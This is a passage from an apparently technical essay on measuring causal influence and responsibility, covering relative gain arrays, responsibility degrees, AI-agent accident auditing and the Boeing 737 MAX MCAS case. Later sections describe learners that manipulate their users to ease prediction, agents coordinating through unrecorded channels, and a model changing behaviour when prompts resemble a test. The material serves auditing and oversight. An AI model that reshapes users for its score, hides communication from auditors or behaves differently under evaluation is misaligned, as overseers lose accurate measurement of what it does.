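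In GPT-2 small's naming task, seven of the ten attention heads that could be tested followed the same law, which suggests that at least some of the model's "dormant" backup heads were active all along. CoAx works whether the backups were dormant or active, because it measures only how much a component's effect grows.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also describes a gradual change. As the experimenters removed ten heads from the model Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and the activity of heads that suppress copying fell almost to zero. A proportional response would produce this pattern, but so would several backups switching on at different points. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backups did not reproduce the response, so the backups seem to react to changes that reach them through other parts of the model.

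### How one loop changes another's effect

Engineers face a related problem when they have to decide which controller should regulate which output in a plant with several inputs and outputs. Suppose two rooms share a thin wall, and each heater warms its own room by 1 degree per unit of output and the other room by 0.5. If heater 2 stays fixed, one more unit from heater 1 warms room 1 by 1 degree. But if a controller adjusts heater 2 to keep room 2 at a constant temperature, it offsets the extra heat by cutting heater 2's output by 0.5 units, and room 1 warms by only 0.75 degrees.

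Edgar Bristol's relative gain array, which engineers have used since the late 1960s, compares these two effects. *On Use of the Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse for Evaluating the RGA* (2021) defines the relative gain as

λ = effect with the other loops open / effect with the other loops closed and controlling perfectly.

For heater 1 and room 1 it is 1/0.75 = 1.33. The full array for the two rooms is:

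| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heater 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| Heater 2 | −0.33 | 1.33 |

A value of 1 is ideal, because the other controller then makes no difference. The negative values mean that the other controller reverses a heater's effect. If an engineer used heater 2 to control room 1, and heater 1 to hold room 2 constant, one more unit from heater 2 would make heater 1 cut its output by two units, and room 1 would end up 1.5 degrees colder. A controller tuned while the other loop was off would push room 1 the wrong way.

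An analyst can calculate the whole array from the table of ordinary effects by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the transposed inverse matrix. *Comparative Studies on Decentralized Multiloop PID Controller Design Using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2013) gives this formula and the settled effects for Wood and Berry's model of a distillation column:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
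| Input 1 | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| Input 2 | −18.9 | −19.4 |

The relative gain of input 1 on output 1 is 2.01. The input's effect is 12.8 when input 2 stays fixed, but 6.4, about half as much, when a second controller uses input 2 to hold output 2 constant.

Relative gains do not depend on the units of the inputs and outputs. Each row and column adds up to 1, but the values are not shares, since some are negative and others exceed 1. The definitions of relative gain and Op imply that the logarithm of a relative gain's absolute value is the Op of the other controllers for a push on that input. For heater 1 and room 1, this is 0.29 nats.

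The array describes the extreme case of perfect control, which no real controller achieves. If heater 2 had a loop gain of 4, heater 1 would warm room 1 by 0.8 degrees instead of 0.75. The results also depend on how the analyst groups the inputs. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) uses the method to match controls to measurements in a simulated cement plant. When the modellers replaced a single flow of cooling air with three separate flows, the recommended matches changed.

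### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

A relative gain shows that two controllers interact but not whether they duplicate each other or need each other. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, separates these cases. The starting point is the maximum effect of each input, and of each set of inputs, on the average outcome. For two inputs, the parts are:

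- redundant effect = the smaller of the two separate effects;
- unique effect of an input = its separate effect minus the redundant effect;
- synergistic effect = the joint effect minus the larger separate effect.

Jansma applies this to logic gates, which we can picture as ways of wiring two switches to an emergency heater. The outcome is 1 if the heater runs and 0 if it doesn't. The switches are independent and have the same probability of being on. The values in the table are derived from the definitions.

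| Wiring | Each switch on 10% of the time | Each switch on 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Either switch runs the heater | 0.9 redundant, 0.1 synergistic | 0.1 redundant, 0.9 synergistic |
| Heater needs both switches | 0.1 redundant, 0.9 synergistic | 0.9 redundant, 0.1 synergistic |
| Heater runs if exactly one switch is on | 0.8 redundant, 0.2 synergistic | 0.8 redundant, 0.2 synergistic |
| Only the first switch works | 1 unique to the first switch | 1 unique to the first switch |

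A heater runs if either of two switches is on. When both are usually off, turning on either one starts the heater, so the switches duplicate each other. When both are usually on, stopping the heater requires turning off both. How the switches share control therefore depends on their usual positions, even though the wiring is the same.

Jansma found the same dependence on context in cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. In one automaton, each cell's next state depends on whether exactly one of its neighbours is on. A single intervention can control a cell's next state if the row starts with one cell on, but not if the cells start in random states.

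The definition of redundancy has a serious weakness, because it compares only the sizes of effects and so treats two equal effects as the same effect. Suppose two heaters each add 1 degree to a room, whatever the other does. Their separate effects are 1 degree each and their joint effect is 2, so the formulas give 1 degree of redundancy, 1 degree of synergy and no unique effect. But the heaters neither duplicate nor depend on each other. Jansma notes that other definitions of redundancy are possible. An analyst who suspects this problem can check whether the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones.

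The number of parts also grows very fast with the number of inputs. Two inputs give 4 parts, three give 18 and four give 166, because single inputs, pairs and larger groups can all duplicate one another's information.

### Responsibility for a single event

After an accident, people usually want to know who caused it, and the average behavior of the components may not answer that question. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first published in 2004) starts from the ordinary test of whether the event would have happened without the component. This test fails when there are more causes than the event needed. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single vote changed the result, so by this test nobody caused the victory.

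Their solution is to count how many other things would have to change before the component became decisive. If the smallest such number is k, the component's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1).

In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's vote decided the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to about 1.8 in the first vote and 6 in the second, rather than to 1, so they are not shares.

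The measure can distinguish a cause from its backup. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Suzy's degree is 1/2, because her throw would become decisive with one change, Billy not throwing. Billy's degree is 0. Likewise, the main thermostat would score 1/2 for keeping the pipes from freezing on a particular night, and its idle twin would score 0. Distinguishing the two children requires a model that records whose rock hit the bottle. In a simpler model that records only who threw, both have a degree of 1/2.

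Components with equal degrees can also have unequal roles. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an abstract example, restated here with valves. A room is cold because a main valve and two branch valves are all closed. Hot water would flow if the main valve and at least one branch valve were open. Each valve has a degree of 1/2, because opening one other valve would make it decisive. But water can't flow unless the main valve is open, whereas either branch valve can substitute for the other. The main valve's Shapley share is therefore 2/3, and each branch valve's is 1/6.

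Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an operator who pressed a mislabelled switch might be fully responsible for the result but have little blame. Neither measure accounts for a person's intentions or the alternatives they had, so Chockler and Halpern do not offer them as complete theories of moral responsibility.

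### Effects that pass through other agents

In a long process, one decision changes what everyone does afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The AI recommended treatments, which the clinician could override. In one run the treatment failed, and the researchers estimated that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10.

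They split this effect into two routes. They first had both agents act as they would have after the override, but left the override itself out of the patient's treatment. The agents' later decisions accounted for 0.374, or 45.6% of the effect. The remaining 54.4% came from the changes that the override caused in the patient's condition.

They then used Shapley shares to divide between the clinician and the AI the part of the effect that passed through decisions. Adding the separate effects would not have worked, because the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95% across 8,728 alternative actions in failed treatments. In the simulation, the clinician's share fell as her trust in the AI rose and reached zero when she never overrode it.

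In the step-10 example, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest holding the clinician responsible for 73.5% of the effect if she couldn't have predicted how the AI would respond. The other 26.5% passed through the AI's later recommendations. This distinction helps anyone investigating an overseer separate the consequences she could have foreseen from those that depended on an unfamiliar system.

The method works less well for components that act only through others. In another test, a language model acted as a planner, giving instructions to two simulated robots that collected and delivered objects. When the experimenters made one robot pick up a different object, the planner told it to deliver the object somewhere else. The method gave the robot all the credit for the resulting change and the planner none, because the planner's instructions affected the world only through the robot's actions.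 A manager who only gives instructions would also score zero.

All these figures also require assumptions about how random events would have turned out if history had gone differently. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions often fail in practice.

### Auditing accidents with many agents

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for investigating accidents among AI agents and robots. Every agent must sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it acted on, and the system seals these records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. After an accident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, calculates degrees of responsibility for the rest, and reruns the events without each supposed cause to check the result. It also checks whether each agent broke a duty, such as an instruction to stop a machine before a worker enters. An agent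 can therefore be a cause without being at fault, or break a duty without affecting the outcome.

Du and Chen tested it on a group of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. In 95% to 98% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, because the aggregator was supposed to keep the solver's mistake from spreading. Methods that attribute each failure to a single component can't represent this shared responsibility.

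The table gives the average error in assigning responsibility, where zero is perfect.

| Method | Mathematics failures | Simulated robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model asked to name the culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0 |

A version of Audita without access to the correct mathematical answers did slightly better, at 0.159. But with the smallest language model, Shapley shares had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

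These comparisons favour Audita because Du and Chen scored every method against the quantity Audita calculates, which is Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, adjusted for duties. A Shapley share could be correct by its own definition and still count as an error. Their test of 300 simulated accidents that nobody caused is less open to this objection. Audita assigned no blame in that test, while the language models named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

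Another test shows how easily one agent can give another causal influence over a harm. An agent with valid credentials can follow the rule "cause harm only if a particular colleague sends a message", so the colleague's innocent message becomes necessary for the harm. In all 600 incidents of this kind, Audita assigned the innocent agent a degree of responsibility of 1 but did not find it at fault, because it had broken no duty. Such findings depend on the duties people write down. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the conclusions about fault changed in 69.8% of cases.

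An exact calculation also becomes slow as the number of possible causes grows:

| Possible causes | Time per accident |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 | 0.92 seconds |
| 12 | 15 seconds |
| 14 | 62.1 seconds |

The time roughly doubles with each additional cause. At that rate, 20 causes would take about an hour and 30 would take about seven weeks.

Audita also needs to rerun the events and see all the communication between agents. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, no better than the language models' 41% to 51%. When the experimenters moved 31% of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels, Audita could no longer trace some of the responsibility. The evidence so far comes from simulations. Audita also covers only events that happen at a definite moment, such as a pipe bursting, and not gradual problems,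 such as a heating system wasting energy over a winter.

### A person's share of joint decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that Chockler and Halpern's kind of measure looks back at one known event. Someone designing a system needs to know how much a human operator will contribute on average, across events that haven't happened yet. Their measure is a ratio of two entropies:

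human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

Z is the final action, and Y is everything the automation sensed, concluded and recommended. The ratio is the proportion of the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. If the operator always follows the automation's recommendation, no uncertainty remains and her score is 0. If her decisions are statistically independent of the automation's, her score is 1.

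Douer and Meyer consider a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who makes the final decision. They conclude that a person's share of the influence is often low even when she performs major functions, so a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" can be misleading.

In a simplified version, half of the objects are targets, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the operator and the machine each get an independent yes-or-no reading. If the machine is right 95% of the time and the operator 80%, she makes the fewest mistakes by always following the machine. Her score is then 0, even though she has the final say on every decision.

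The score can also understate the operator's control. Suppose she is right 95% of the time and the machine 80%. Her best policy is to ignore the machine, which then has no effect on any decision. But the two still agree 77% of the time, because both are usually right about the same objects. Knowing the machine's reading therefore helps to predict her decision, so she scores only 0.78, while an operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 1.

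The measure treats any information that the person and machine share as the machine's contribution. This resembles the problem of the perfect backup, where each component looks unimportant because the other would have done the same. Crediting the machine this way is reasonable for measuring what the person adds to the automation, but not for measuring how much she causes. To measure that, an experimenter could change the machine's recommendation at random and record how often the person's decision changed.

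The measure also gives the same score to an operator whose approval is necessary and one who can only stop an automatic action, because Douer and Meyer's model assumes that both make an active decision every time. In practice, an overseer with a veto may not be paying attention. The model also assumes that the system's behaviour stays statistically stable and that the operator knows how reliable the machine is.

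*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports later experiments in which Douer and Meyer compared the responsibility predicted by the model with the responsibility calculated from participants' choices and the responsibility participants felt. The prediction was positively related to both. The calculated responsibility mediated about half of the relationship between predicted and felt responsibility. But in both experiments, participants' sense of responsibility depended mainly on other subjective factors, such as how capable they thought they and the system were, so asking operators how much control they have is a poor substitute for measuring it.

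## Auditing a component for control nobody intended

An audit looks for a gap between what a component can do to an outcome and what its designers meant it to do. It uses the measurements already described, but it has to begin with the permitted effects, because the power to warm a room by 3 degrees is a fault in one component and the whole purpose of another. A full audit has six steps:

1. Write down which outcomes the component may move, by how much, over what period and how many times. A limit on each action does not limit the total.
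2. List every path from the component to those outcomes. A control structure, like the ones analysts draw in STPA, covers the intended paths. The auditor then adds any that run through users' habits, stored data, shared sensors and other components.
3. Measure the realised effect, the disturbance removal and the maximum effect, since any of these can be zero while another is large.
4. Test the component together with others, many times in a row, and with failed sensors. Some tests should disable several parts at once, because a backup can hide the influence of the part it replaces.
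5. Compare each result with the permitted limit. If a test found no effect, record the smallest effect it could have detected.
6. Repeat the audit whenever someone changes the component, its sensors, its training or the people who work with it.

### The room's override

The emergency override in the heated room switches on a second heater, which adds 5 degrees of warmth. Suppose the owner fits a timer that turns this heater off four steps after each press, and decides that the override may warm the room by at most 2 degrees. The table, calculated from the equations for the stepped room, shows what an auditor would find. On the cold, mild and warm nights, d is −10, 0 and 5 respectively.

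| What the auditor checks | Finding | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | The second heater warms the room, and the thermostat responds by cutting the main heater | – |
| Realised effect | None in years of logs | Yes |
| Disturbance removal | None; on a mild night, leaving the override on raises the weather's effect from 0.2 to 1 degree per degree | No limit set |
| Maximum effect of one press | 0.9 degrees (cold), 1.2 (mild), 1.7 (warm) | Yes |
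| Repeated presses | 1 degree (cold), 3 (mild), 5 (warm) | No |
| Repeated presses with the main heater ordered off | 5 degrees on any night | No |
| Repeated presses with the sensor stuck at the set point | 5 degrees on any night | No |
| One press after the owner lengthens the timer to eight steps | 1.0 degree (cold), 1.8 (mild), 2.8 (warm) | No |

A tester who pressed the switch once on each kind of night would approve the override. On a mild night, the room first exceeds the limit during the third consecutive press. The timer limits the heating from each press, but only the second heater's power limits the total. Replacing that heater with one that adds only 2 degrees would keep every tested combination within the limit, along with any the auditor didn't think to test.

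The row on disturbance removal shows a different kind of problem. When the override stays on through a mild night, the thermostat turns the main heater off completely and can't respond if the night gets slightly colder. The override therefore stops another component from removing disturbances, though it removes none itself. The owner set no limit on this effect because he hadn't thought of it, so the audit also reveals a gap in the list of permitted effects.

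### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air) is too high. It activates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up.

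According to the US House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation, and only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing let MCAS activate at those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could move 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so reaching the end of its travel would have taken seven uncorrected activations under the original limit but only two under the new one.

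The pilots' own response could lead to further activations. When they used the switches that moved the stabiliser electrically, MCAS reset and could activate again five seconds later. Any movement the pilots had not undone stayed in place. If they undid 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees, for example, the stabiliser would reach the end of its travel during the third activation. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times.

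MCAS also used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read 21 degrees higher than the other. Pushing the nose down did not bring the reading back to normal, so MCAS kept responding to a measurement error. The heated room's thermostat has the same weakness.

Boeing had already built a more restricted version of MCAS for the KC-46 military tanker. That version moved the stabiliser only once per activation, had limited power to push the nose down and used at least two sensors. Pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick. Pulling back on the 737 MAX's control column normally interrupts nose-down trimming too, but Boeing disabled that function while MCAS was active.

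Each of these features falls under a different part of the audit, and Boeing employees had evidence about all of them before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017.

| Problem | Part of the audit that would have exposed it | Evidence at Boeing before certification |
|---|---|---|
| The limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | Repeating the audit after a change | Managers approved the redesign in March 2016, but Boeing did not update some certification documents |
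| MCAS could activate repeatedly | Testing repetition and comparing the total with the limit | In June 2016, a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft |
| MCAS used one sensor | Testing with a failed sensor | In December 2015, an engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS |
| Pilots could be slow to respond | Testing MCAS and the crew together | In a 2012 simulation, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic" |

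Engineers had asked several of the right questions, but the answers they got were opinions. When one employee asked in June 2016 what would happen if MCAS received faulty data, a colleague replied that it would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. Another employee wrote that he didn't consider repeated activation a safety issue, except that a pilot who fought MCAS could end up with the plane badly out of trim. Boeing later told the House Transportation Committee that its experts had expected crews to manage a faulty sensor with well-understood techniques. Feeding a false reading into a simulator and letting MCAS activate repeatedly would have tested all these beliefs.

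Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within 3 seconds, during which MCAS would move the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees. At that rate, MCAS reaches the original limit in about 2 seconds and the new one in about 9, so after the redesign a slow response left pilots with much more movement to reverse. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the control column in less than 2 seconds, but he did not start trimming until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for 10 seconds. The simulator tests behind the assessment had never let MCAS reach the new limit of 2.5 degrees.

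The influence of MCAS also depended on who was flying. On the previous flight, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations, they worked out that they should cut off the electric trim, and they landed safely. On the flight that crashed, the captain kept control by trimming until he handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. For most of both flights, the pilots cancelled much of what MCAS did, so the aircraft's path during that time would have been a poor guide to the most MCAS could do.

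Boeing classified an unintended activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous", so it did not have to perform the more rigorous analyses that trace the consequences of individual failures. But in choosing that classification, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly and in time, and those analyses might have cast doubt on that assumption. An auditor should not use an untested estimate of a component's influence to decide how thoroughly to test it.

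These problems are easier to pick out after two crashes than they would have been among the results for every system on an aircraft, but the redesign did address the same features. Boeing (2019) announced that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than pilots could counteract with the control column. The last change limits the effect on the aircraft, whereas the original limit applied to the angle of the stabiliser.

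### Learning systems that change their own users

MCAS followed fixed rules and could not learn to exploit a faulty sensor. A learning system can be harder to audit because its training may reward effects its designers never considered. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents simple tests for learners that use the second method.

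An incentive can be at one of three stages. It is "present" if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is "pursued" if the learner actually behaves that way. A recommender that can't detect its effect on its audience may ignore an incentive that is present, but a change to the training method could reveal it.

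In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the error but removes the 1 from the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it lowers its error this way.

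Ordinary training passed the test because it adjusts each prediction only to reduce the present error, and the benefit comes one step later. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. It selects learners by their results after many steps, so it favours any that happen to predict more than 0.5. Adding population-based training led to high rates of failure, although the definition of error was the same.

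In the second test, an agent plays a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its present reward but helps it in the next round. An agent trained to maximize only its present reward should therefore never cooperate, yet some learning algorithms produced agents that did. Those algorithms included versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which actions bring reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected its users' interests and whether they stayed. Recommenders with population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and more. They also changed the user base more than other recommenders with the same accuracy. As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so no learner stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the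 simulated recommender.

The experiments are small, and the researchers deliberately built the opportunity to cheat into each environment, so the results don't show how often real recommenders exploit such opportunities. But they do show that auditors can't rely on reading a system's objective, because a change to the training method alone can change what the system learns to influence. Krueger and colleagues kept their first two tests simple because a learner might pass a more complicated one only by not yet having worked out how to exploit its users.

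Later work has examined the related problem that users also adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) compares two ways of evaluating a new language model. A benchmark gives the old and new models the same prompts, while a live experiment gives them to different groups of users, who may change what they ask. Suppose a new model scores 30 points higher on one kind of task and the same on everything else. If that task makes up half of a benchmark, the new model's average is 15 points higher. If live users have learned from the old model not to bother with the task, and it makes up 2% of their requests, the gap in the live experiment is 0.6 points. That gap may grow over several months as users discover what the new model can do.

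A short live test could therefore miss most of a component's eventual influence on its users, and a benchmark would miss any influence on what those users ask for. An auditor can run both and keep the live test going until users' requests stop changing. Neither method shows whether the model gains anything from the change in requests.

### Motive and ability

A component can have the ability to influence something without any motive to do so, as MCAS and the override did. It can also have a motive without the ability. For example, a chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, but it can't make that happen. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois, Everitt and colleagues, 2020) formally defines "control incentives", which require both ability and motive. The same researchers now call these "instrumental control incentives".

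The definition concerns an agent that makes a decision D to maximise a utility U. The agent has such an incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation it could face and some alternative decision d for which

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

Both averages are for that situation. On the left, X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d, while the actual decision is used everywhere else. This isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that passes through X.

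Their example is a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online affects attendance, and attendance affects test results, so she can have an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, and she would prevent it if she could, but her decision doesn't affect whether students are ill, so she has no instrumental control incentive on illness. An earlier definition by Everitt and others required only that she would benefit from controlling a variable, so it would have counted illness.

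A simple check on a causal diagram can rule out this kind of incentive. The diagram must have a path of arrows that leads from the decision to X and then on to the utility:

D → … → X → … → U.

If there is no such path, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X. If there is one, the agent may have that incentive, depending on the actual probabilities and payoffs. The check applies only to a single decision in a diagram without loops. An analyst would have to unroll a feedback loop in time before using it, and even then it would not directly cover a thermostat that makes a new decision at every step.

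A heating controller might get a higher score the closer a sensor's reading is to the set point. It can affect the reading, and therefore the score, by changing the room temperature. If it can also blow warm air directly at the sensor, the diagram has a second path, which shows a possible incentive to influence the reading without heating the room. An auditor would still need to measure how far the warm air can shift the reading and check whether the controller ever uses this path.

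An agent can also influence a variable without gaining anything from doing so. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses the broader term "impact incentives" for an agent's tendency to influence something, whether that helps the agent or is only a side effect. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. If a recommender changes users' tastes because that raises its score, changing the score may stop it, but if the change is a side effect, removing the incentive may make no difference. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that a behaviour can still happen incidentally after the incentive for it is removed.

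Measuring influence alone can't distinguish these cases. EELMA, for example, can estimate how much a language-model agent's actions affect later states, but not whether the agent was seeking those effects. An audit should usually start with the measurement anyway, because a component that exceeds its permitted limit needs attention whatever its motive, and a motive it can't act on is less urgent.

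### Effects that build up between components

AI applications often combine parts from several organisations. For example, one company might train the language model, another host it, and a third add instructions, filters and a database. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that most audits test either individual parts, such as the model, or the whole application. They use "cascade" to mean the way each part's effects pass to the next and combine.

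In their hypothetical example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental-health chatbot. The system retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. A separate service classifies the situation as a mental-health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. A language model writes a therapeutic response based on that plan, and the employee's passing remark becomes a formal case with a report on file.

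An auditor who tested each part separately might find nothing wrong. The database retrieved relevant messages, the classifier erred on the side of caution, and the language model followed the plan it was given. The problem arises because the classifier rates the remark as more serious when it also receives the retrieved messages. Testing the whole chatbot would catch the unwanted report if the tests included a remark like this from someone who had recently worked late, but it wouldn't show which part to change.

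Neumann and Singh identify three obstacles to finding such effects. Parts can interact through loops or repeated calls, so the result may depend on a particular combination. Each organisation can usually inspect only the parts it manages. The set of parts can also change from one request to the next, especially when an AI agent chooses its own tools. They propose research on tracing data and changes in behaviour across the whole chain but do not test a method, so their case for such audits is stronger than their guidance on how to conduct one.

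The 737 MAX had a similar visibility problem. An international review of its certification, quoted by the House Transportation Committee, found that disconnected groups within the FAA had received only fragments of information about MCAS, which made it hard for staff to recognise what the system could do. The reviewers believed that a full description would probably have led the FAA to discover that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

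An auditor can rarely test every combination. Twenty components that can each be working or failed have 1,048,576 combinations but only 190 pairs. She could test all the pairs first, then larger groups that share a sensor, a database or a path to the same outcome. In the room, one pair test would be to try the override with the main heater ordered off. She could also tag each request with a random change at one part and record how far the change travels, which would reveal some of the links between parts that no single organisation can see.

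### False alarms, missed channels and behaviour under test

An audit of many components will raise false alarms. Suppose 2 components out of 100 have unintended influence, and the auditor's test flags 80% of components that have it and 5% of those that don't. On average she will get 1.6 genuine alarms and 4.9 false ones, so three quarters of the alarms will be false. If she retests the flagged components on new data and keeps only those flagged again, about one alarm in six will be false, but she will find only 64% of the components with unintended influence.

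She could use a stricter test from the start. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by 100 keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole audit to 5% or less. The earlier experiment with a 1-degree push at the heater would then need about 935 independent readings in each arm instead of 393. The extra readings may be worth taking for components that could do serious harm.

Repeating the audit after every change makes a false alarm more likely. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an auditor who runs separate tests after 20 harmless changes has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses the related problem of checking results repeatedly while the data from one comparison are still arriving. Its test compares a model's behaviour before and after a modification, and limits the false-alarm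 rate despite the repeated checks.

The test also has an adjustable tolerance, which lets the auditor ignore changes too small to matter and could serve as a permitted limit. In case studies of toxic language and translation quality, hundreds of prompts were enough to detect a change. However, the test covers only the behaviour the auditor chooses to score. If she scored only rudeness, the test would detect that a modified model had become ruder but not that users had started to rely on it more.

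A missed channel can do more damage to an audit than a false alarm, because the audit leaves out any influence the component has through that channel. AI agents that are supposed to be isolated might still have some way to communicate, so auditors should test channels they assume are closed. For example, they can give one agent a random number and check whether another agent's behavior depends on it. The test only detects routes the agents use while it is running, so a negative result doesn't prove that the channel is closed.

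A component may also behave differently when tested. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave an AI model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same tasks with different wording around them. Some prompts resembled an examination or warned that someone would review the model's reasoning. Others praised either caution or competence. Praising caution slightly improved accuracy when the model was set to reason at length, and led to fewer confidently wrong answers. Praising competence led to shorter answers and more confidently wrong ones.

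The paper suggests that the model may have learned in training to associate certain phrases with a careful style, but it doesn't claim to have found the internal mechanism. Nor do these results show that the model recognised a test and tried to deceive anyone. Whatever the cause, the change in behaviour is a problem for an auditor, because if she tests a component only with prompts that look like an examination, she may measure an influence that it doesn't have in ordinary use. She can check by presenting the same tasks with and without the signs of a test and reporting the difference.

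People also behave differently when they are being tested. A clerk who knows that an auditor has inserted faulty recommendations may check them more carefully. The pilots who demonstrated that the 737 MAX met its safety requirements were test pilots, who generally have more skill and experience than airline pilots and know more about the aircraft. An auditor can reduce this problem by using ordinary operators and inserting test cases at unpredictable times during normal work, as long as a safeguard outside the test prevents any real harm.

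### What the rules require

Current rules on human oversight do not generally require anyone to measure how much an overseer, or the system she oversees, determines the outcome. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to let people monitor the systems, disregard or override their outputs, and stop them. It does not require anyone to measure how often an intervention changes the result or arrives in time. The Act also requires testing against metrics chosen in advance, which could include the measures described here, but it doesn't specify them. For systems that continue to learn in use, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, but the Act doesn't prescribe a test for this. These requirements take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

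Aviation rules are older and more detailed, but they left similar gaps. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond, and according to the House Transportation Committee, no specific rule required it to. After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed the certification of MCAS and found that Boeing had provided incomplete information, but they concluded in a draft report, which the agency never finalised, that Boeing had complied with the rules.
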